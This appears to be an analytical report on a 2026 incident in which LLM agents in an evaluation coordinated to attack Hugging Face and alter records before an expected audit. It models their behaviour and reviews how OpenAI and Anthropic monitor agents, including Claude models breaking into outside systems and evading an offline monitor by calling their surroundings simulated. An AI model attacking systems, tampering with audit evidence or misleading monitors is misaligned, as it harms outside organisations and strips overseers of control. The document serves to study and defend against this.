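| "Major global lead" | 11 July, 08:18 | 0.0016 | 0.38 | 49% |
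| "HDF/Kubernetes swarm" | 11 July, 11:12 | 0.0032 | 0.24 | 67% |
| Running commands on the servers | 11 July, 16:00 | 0.0064 | 0.135 | 85% |

An agent that is 95% sure of an audit attacks from the start. One that is 60% sure stays out until the file-reading discovery lowers the threshold to 56%, and one that is 10% sure never attacks. The agents with the strongest beliefs form the plateau, and most of the others join in steps after the discoveries. This resembles Kuran's model of revolutions, except that each agent responds to news rather than to how many others have joined.

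### How closely each version matched the record

Graber chose six features of the record, set a tolerance for each, and tested a series of models against them. The first model had five adjustable parameters, one belief shared by all agents, and no discoveries.

| Feature | Record | First model | Varied beliefs, discoveries supplied, no coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that ever attacked | 57% | 54% | 58% |
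| Share attacking during the plateau | 22% | No plateau | 21% |
| Time when half of those present were attacking, 11 July | 09:30 | 09:30 | 11:30 |
| Share attacking late on 11 July | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
| Attackers' median time left on arrival, relative to other agents' | 3.9 times | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |

The first model failed to reproduce the plateau at all 3,454 parameter settings for which the calculation converged. Its agents differ only in when they arrive and when their runs end, so attacking becomes worthwhile for hundreds of them at once. The model therefore cannot produce a minority that attacks for more than a day while the majority stays out. An S-shaped curve with three adjustable parameters and no theory behind it fit the cumulative share of attackers better, with a typical error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with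 5.4 for the model.

Given the times of the six discoveries, the model could match total participation, the time of the rise, the late share and the attackers' longer remaining time simultaneously. But it still produced no plateau, and at least 260 agents joined in a single hour. Letting beliefs vary fixed both problems. Graber then removed the agents' advance knowledge of when discoveries would come and set the parameter *a* to zero, so no agent's payoff depended on what the others did. This version matched five of the six features, with a typical error of about 2.1 points.

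The model narrowly missed the late share, producing 83% when the tolerance required at least 85%. It can recruit more agents by the end only if fewer of them have very weak beliefs, but then too many attack overall or the plateau is too low. None of Graber's 1,439 attempts with log-normal beliefs matched all four of the late share, the plateau, the time of the rise and total participation. The timeline shows which agents the model gets wrong. At 22:00 on 11 July, 565 agents were on the board, including 39 that had never attacked and nine that had attacked and stopped.

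### Did the agents influence one another?

The fit without coupling suggests that agents could have joined the attack for the same reasons at the same time, without reacting to how many others had joined. Setting a to zero removes only the effect of other agents' attacks on what an agent stands to gain. Agents in the model still learn of every discovery, as the real agents did from posts on the board, and the model takes as given when each agent found the board. The fit therefore doesn't show that isolated agents would have attacked.

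*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that the misbehaviour spread like an epidemic. One agent comes up with an unsafe strategy, and others adopt it and pass it on. To test whether agents adopt such strategies, the researchers told them to continue unfinished work whose earlier steps were already heading towards a forbidden action. Across 20 scenarios, the four model set-ups caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks with unsafe earlier work. The rates for tasks with unsafe earlier work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the harmful action directly.

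Agents that rarely start misbehaving may therefore readily continue misbehavior that has already begun. But Wu and colleagues inserted the unsafe work themselves and did not observe it spreading from agent to agent. They also say that reports of the attack don't establish the complete causal chain.

Graber suggests a test that could help separate the two explanations. It would compare agents that had received an assignment originating with a coordinator to agents that hadn't, where both groups arrived at the same hour with the same time left. If the first group attacked earlier or more often, influence from particular agents mattered as well as public news. The published timeline doesn't record assignments, so only OpenAI or the reviewers could supply the data.

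### Why the model can't produce the discoveries

Graber also tried to make the model generate the discoveries itself. In these versions every attacker searches at the same rate, so discoveries arrive in proportion to the number of attackers. The discoveries came after the rise they were supposed to cause, typically 11 hours after it in a version with one discovery and 20 hours after it in a version where knowledge accumulated gradually. If only attackers search, no discovery can happen until an attack has begun, so discoveries can't start it. Agents that expect discoveries also prefer to let others make them.

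The real discoveries came about once per thousand agent-hours of attacking, roughly the rate expected if the whole group were searching. But six discoveries are too few to confirm this, and which agents made them suggests that particular agents mattered. One agent found both the credentials and the way to read files. It had been searching for credentials on an assignment that traced back to the agent that started the board. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers soon became an important coordinator of the attack.

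In Graber's account, the discoveries were made by about a dozen coordinating agents and the agents they assigned work to. A mean-field model leaves out this structure because it records only the number of attackers. If 500 agents are attacking, removing any 12 of them lowers the model's discovery rate by 2.4%. In the real attack, removing the dozen or so coordinators might have prevented most of the discoveries.

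Graber divides the agents into three tiers:

- **Producers**, a dozen or so, ran the risky experiments that led to discoveries and directed other agents.
- **Replicators**, around a hundred, reproduced the discoveries and packaged them for the board.
- **Appliers**, roughly 700, used the results and joined the attack.

The mean-field model describes only the appliers, which read the same posts and were similar enough to treat as interchangeable. An average could therefore describe most of the attackers fairly well but miss the few that made the attack possible.

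Graber proposes modeling the whole attack as a game in which a few major players make public discoveries and a large population responds to them. Mathematicians have studied games with major players, but Graber knows of none in which a major player exerts its influence through a sudden, irreversible breakthrough. Nobody has yet built or tested this model.

### How strong is the evidence?

All the models were fitted to one incident, and each new model was tested on the same record that had exposed the previous one's failures. Graber took some precautions against fitting by trial and error, such as writing down predictions before running the later models and rechecking the best results with shorter time steps. No model was fitted to the attackers' longer remaining time, and the code and data are public. But the searches covered tens of thousands of parameter settings, and good fits were rare.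 Of 3,001 runs that were not given the discoveries in advance, only 88 fit better than the S-shaped curve.

That comparison also favours the model, because it used the six discovery times, which the S-shaped curve did not have. This makes the model's match to the hour of the rise much less impressive. The times are also approximate, because the transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions and Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them.

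Nobody has measured the agents' beliefs. The model fits only if about a fifth of the agents were almost certain of an audit and a tenth to a fifth strongly doubted there would be one. The transcripts could show whether this is true, but they are not public. Some agents did write down probabilities for related questions.

The values of ψ are hard to take literally. With the values in the table and Graber's estimates of the hours spent attacking, about ten agents should have been able to alter their records by the time of the last discovery. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had erased earlier entries from its transcript by 13 July, although some could falsify new ones. It makes more sense to read ψ as what agents believed they could do. In that case, the model explains the attack with three quantities that nobody observed: the expected audit, the expected ability to defeat it and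 the perceived risk.

The version without coupling also assumes that agents care only about their own scores. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and pressured them to take part. A model of purely selfish agents can reproduce the number of attackers over time and still be wrong about why they attacked.

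Experiments could supply evidence from more than one incident. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers on an offline network. One configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for them to start coordinating. The experiment reproduced an early step of the incident, but not the decision to attack. Researchers could use a similar set-up to vary what agents believe about the scorer and count how many misbehave.

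### Three levers and their costs

An operator could prevent this kind of attack by changing any one of three quantities in the model, and could change two of them without detecting any agent.

If agents are certain that nobody checks how they got their answers (π = 0), they have no reason to alter the record. Graber proves that no agent then attacks, whatever the values of ψ, η, a and ε. But to make agents certain of this, the operator has to give up checking for cheating and say so, which defeats much of the purpose of an evaluation. A more credible audit gives agents a stronger reason to tamper with the evidence. Adding the missing check to OpenAI's scorer would not have prevented the attack, since the agents already believed the check existed.

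Graber recommends preventing agents from altering the record, which requires security work such as keeping logs that nobody can edit and giving agents as little access as possible. If neither a single agent nor the group can change the record (ψ = a = 0), attacking carries a risk and brings no benefit, so no agent attacks unless it is completely certain of an audit or sees no risk at all. Graber concedes that this result is close to true by definition, because altering the record is the only reason to attack in the model.

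If the record is only partly protected, the most convinced agents still have a reason to attack. With η at 0.001, keeping ψ at 0.0001 stops only agents whose belief is below 0.91, and raising that threshold to 0.99 requires cutting ψ to about 0.00001. The agents also have to know that they can't alter the record. Those that attacked Hugging Face had apparently found no way to erase old entries, but they kept trying.

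**Perceived risk.** The operator can also make agents expect to be caught, for instance with tripwires. The evaluation stays credible, but the perceived risk needed to deter an agent depends on beliefs and abilities that the operator can't measure. In the simplified case, this risk, η, must be at least πψ/(1 − π). After all six discoveries, the minimum is 0.64% per hour, about six times the fitted value, for an agent that is 50% sure of an audit. It rises to 5.8% for an agent that is 90% sure and 63% for one that is 99% sure.

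Deterrence requires detection that works and that agents believe in. The model treats η as fixed, but Graber expects agents to lower it if they see others attack without consequences, as they did for days in July.

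## How do AI developers look for misbehaving agents, and what have they found?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe methods ranging from summaries of a million conversations to detectors that run on every token, or piece of a word, a model produces. The summaries have been most useful for finding misuse that many accounts share. Anthropic found single agents that had broken into other organisations' systems only by searching individual records, in one case seven months after the break-in.

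### Patterns across many conversations

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, is one of the methods that rely most on aggregate data. A Claude model summarises each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group. Staff read the descriptions instead of the conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were all sending prompts with a similar structure.

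Like Anthropic's analysis of tool calls, Clio leaves out groups with too few users, so it is badly suited to finding a lone agent.

OpenAI uses AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, diagnose what the model may have done wrong, and group the diagnoses by theme. These conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The judges also found some problems that users didn't seem to have noticed.

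Doubled odds of a violation help narrow a search, but they are weak evidence about any one conversation. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, 98% of those in which the user's mood worsened would still contain none. The method also needs a user, so it doesn't work on agents in training runs, which have none.

### Why routine tests missed a fault

The routing error at Anthropic in August 2025 was a server fault, not model misbehaviour, but it is a good test of average-based monitoring because the company was already measuring quality. Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. None of these revealed the error, even in the hour when it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

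Sample size would have been a problem too. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right server and 70% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of questions go to the wrong server, the error's initial rate, the average score falls by 0.08 percentage points, and a test needs more than two million questions for that drop to reach three standard deviations. If 16% go to the wrong server, the test needs about 5,600. An engineer who tested the two kinds of server separately would need only about 330 questions on each.

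Even a very large test can miss a routing error if its questions aren't routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

The share of requests also understated how many people the error affected. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A count for each user would have shown this concentration, which an average over requests hides.

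Another of the three faults sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It began on 25 August, and Anthropic reversed the change responsible on 2 September. Such characters are so rare in normal answers that counting them could have revealed the fault, and Anthropic has added a test for them to its release process. But a count like this only helps if somebody thinks of it before the fault occurs.

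Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can look at individual conversations, especially ones users haven't reported as feedback. Anthropic writes that this kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the faults.

### What OpenAI monitors

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI monitored written reasoning mainly in internal coding agents and frontier training runs, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced a new monitoring programme on 18 August.

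The new programme covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, it covers any use with tools. OpenAI eventually aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

The monitoring works in stages, starting with small detectors called activation probes, which examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass on anything suspicious. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the later stages as a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation, and human responders. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system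 detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams at any hour.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the agents it monitors, or one extra server for every five, though this varies a lot between workloads. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company will not bill customers for this extra computing. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tested its research systems and extended the monitoring.

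Monitoring in stages reduces the computing needed. Suppose a probe adds 1% to the computing used by every run and sends 5% of runs to a reviewer, which uses as much computing to examine a run as the agent used to carry it out. The two stages together add 6%, while reviewing every run would add 100%. But staging lowers the detection rate: if each stage independently detects 90% of bad runs, the two together detect 81%. The computing needed for monitoring also grows in proportion to the number of agents, as Sugaya and Wolitzky's result on monitoring capacity would suggest.

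In July 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring had revealed unwanted behaviour in a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Its evaluations had not captured the behaviour, which appeared while a limited number of staff were using the model. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Monitoring was useful here because the deployment was small and staff could stop it.

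### Seven runs among 481 million transcripts

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). According to TechSpot, the review that found the break-ins covered 141,006 evaluation runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, were involved.

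In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment with a fourth incident. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the model's instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.
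- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after trying and failing to abort its task.

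In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. Nothing spread to other agents, so there was no growing group that would have shown up in a population average.

Anthropic missed the January incident in its first review because it used an AI agent to find runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked some. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is now conducting an independent investigation. A more accurate reviewer would not have caught the incident, because it would never have received the missing transcripts.

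Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, evaluations on other subjects, and logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts). It first selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A Claude model reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

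The scan is reassuring about similar incidents, but less than its size suggests. A scan that missed half of all serious cases would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four known cases, and Anthropic designed this scan after learning of them. The first pass would also tend to exclude an agent that did damage without leaving signs of internet access, such as by deleting a colleague's files.

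These exercises were supposed to be offline, so a count of their outside connections would have exposed the configuration error without anyone reading a transcript. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a training run or evaluation if the model probes the limits of its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. A ban on connections can't be the only defence, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

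### Which monitors would have caught these runs?

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on transcripts from the first three incidents. Its cyber classifiers block hacking requests in public products. The auto-mode classifier in Claude Code checks proposed actions before they run. The offline monitor scans transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage and extreme recklessness.

| Monitor and measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
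|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers: share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode: share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor: share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged, after the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The cyber classifiers have the most consistent results but are the least informative about misbehaviour, because they react to hacking, which was the assigned task. They flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, and the instructions alone were enough to trigger them. Anthropic doesn't use them or auto mode in these evaluations because they flag too much.

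The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the monitor's input and left only the model's instructions, actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

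This complicates the case for reading agents' reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. That was true of the internal research model, whose actions and results did not trigger the offline monitor. For Mythos 5, however, the monitor worked better without the reasoning. An operator that can afford it should therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, since either version alone would have missed one of these incidents.

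Mythos 5 itself judged the evidence better when it did not see the earlier reasoning. Anthropic showed each result from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Humans can also make the monitor's mistake. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, and in September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims.

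Anthropic also reports that its new monitors for blocking sandbox escapes reliably catch these behaviours, but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic built the monitors after discovering the first incidents. OpenAI has a similar result for its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks certain actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary tests, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined from the Hugging Face attack. Neither result measures how often the monitor would interrupt a well-behaved agent doing the same exercise.

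### The arithmetic of checking everyone

Suppose an operator checks 1,000,000 runs, of which 10 are bad. Its monitor detects 90% of bad runs and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor will flag nine bad runs and about 1,000 good ones, so only about 0.9% of the flagged runs are bad.

A flag is still strong evidence, because it raises the probability that a run is bad about 900-fold, from 0.001% to 0.9%. But someone has to follow up each flag. At ten minutes each, 1,009 flags take 168 hours, so an operator with a million runs a day would need 21 people to spend their whole working day on them. Reporting only the number of flags would lose this evidence. If false alarms are independent, their number varies by about 32 from one batch of a million runs to the next, so the nine flags from bad runs would not noticeably change the total.

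The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000 for half of the flags to be real. A single monitor is unlikely to be that accurate, which is another reason to check in stages. If a second reviewer detects 90% of the bad runs it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it reduces the 1,009 flags to about eight bad runs and ten good ones. This assumes the monitor and the reviewer make different mistakes. The reviewer adds little if both rely on the same misleading sentence in the agent's reasoning.

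Anthropic's search involved larger numbers, with 9.2 million transcripts passing the first stage. A reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 9,200 of them. The rate would have to be one in 92,000 to leave people with only 100 false alarms.

A monitor that checks each action is more likely to raise a false alarm in a long run, because it has more chances to be wrong. The Mythos 5 run had almost 1,900 actions. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, 85% of well-behaved runs this long will contain at least one flag. This may be why Anthropic counts the Mythos 5 run as a probable miss, although flagging 1% of its actions means about 19 flags. The operator can avoid most of these false alarms by acting only when a monitor flags a sizeable share of a run's actions, but will then miss an agent that does one terrible thing in 1,900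 actions.

### What random audits can establish

An operator that can't check every run might read a random sample in full. Reading a fraction f of all runs catches any particular bad run with probability f, if the reader always recognises it. With k bad runs, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

Reading 1% of a million runs therefore gives a 9.6% chance of finding any of the 10 bad ones. A 95% chance requires reading 26%, or about 260,000 runs. Random audits of 1% were enough to deter selfish agents in the example from repeated games because the penalty was large, but such audits are much less useful for finding an agent that penalties don't deter.

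Audits that find nothing still limit how common misbehaviour can be. If a share p of runs is bad, the chance that n random runs are all good is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn) for small p. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. An operator that finds no bad runs among n can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about

3/n.

| Runs read, with no bad ones found | Upper limit on the rate | Bad runs this still allows in a million |
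|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If the reader recognises only 90% of bad runs, the limits are about 11% higher. The limits don't depend on the size of the population unless the sample is a large part of it, so a sample of 3,000 runs constrains the rate as tightly for a billion runs as for a million. But a rate of 0.1% means a million bad runs in the larger population and a thousand in the smaller.

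Sampling works well for misbehaviour that is merely uncommon. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. A random sample of 12,000 episodes would have a 95% chance of including at least one such episode. The behaviour was concentrated in certain tasks involving the use of a computer or a website, where the rate early in training was about 0.65%. At that rate, an auditor would need to sample only about 460 episodes from those tasks to have the same chance, but would have to suspect the tasks beforehand.

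Rare cases also make it hard to measure how much a monitor misses. In the example of a million runs, one bad run escapes the monitor, and an auditor would have to read about 95% of the unflagged runs for a 95% chance of finding it. OpenAI therefore also tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, alongside audits of internal traffic. By the same formula, a monitor that detects all of 100 simulated attacks misses at most about 3% of attacks like them, with 95% confidence. This result does not show how closely real misbehaviour resembles the simulations, and Anthropic's evaluations before release had not included an exercise like the ones that went wrong.

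### Tracing an alert to one agent

Google had a similar search problem with computer chips. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reported that a few processor cores per several thousand of Google's machines sometimes miscalculated without any error message. One core encrypted data incorrectly but reversed its own mistakes when decrypting it, so the fault appeared only when another core tried to decrypt the data.

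Google had its programs report suspicious errors and the core on which each occurred. Errors spread evenly over many cores probably came from faulty software, while errors from several programs on the same core pointed to the hardware. Suppose 10,000 cores produce 100 reports. If the reports fall at random, the chance that even one core receives three or more is about 0.16%, so three reports about one core are good grounds for testing it, although the total is still 100. But only about half of the cores that Google's engineers suspected turned out to be faulty on closer examination.

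In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers and activity logs. An identifier is a label attached to everything an agent does, and the log records each action under that label. When a server raises an alert, the operator looks up the identifier to find the run, the model version, the task and whoever started it. If agents can start other agents, the log should also record which agent started which, so that staff can trace an alert back to where the assignment came from.

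Identifiers need very little storage, as 17 bits are enough to distinguish 100,000 agents. The log is larger but still manageable. If each agent makes 46 calls an hour and each entry takes a kilobyte, the log grows by about 110 gigabytes a day.

OpenAI's package server lacked this kind of identifier in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Many research workloads used the same shared credential for the server, so OpenAI could not use it to distinguish one agent's requests from another's. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads after the outage in early July. A cruder identifier later helped connect the two companies' investigations, when Hugging Face reported that the name of OpenAI's server appeared in its evidence.

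Reports about a faulty processor core accumulate for months because the core stays in its machine, but most agents finish within minutes and may never be reported a second time. The operator therefore must be able to group reports by task, customer and model version as well as by agent.

Detailed logs can seriously intrude on users' privacy. If an agent reads someone's email and books their medical appointments, a stranger could work out from its logs what illness they have. If the agent shows the same identifier to every website it visits, the websites can combine their records and track its user from site to site.

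An operator can reduce these risks by giving each agent a new identifier for every task and storing the link between identifier and user separately, where staff can see it only after an alert. But outside websites can't then recognise an agent that has caused trouble before. The operator can also record which files an agent opened without recording their contents, although a reviewer may need the contents to judge how serious an action was. Deleting old logs also protects users, but Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, and a 90-day limit would have deleted the January transcripts by then.
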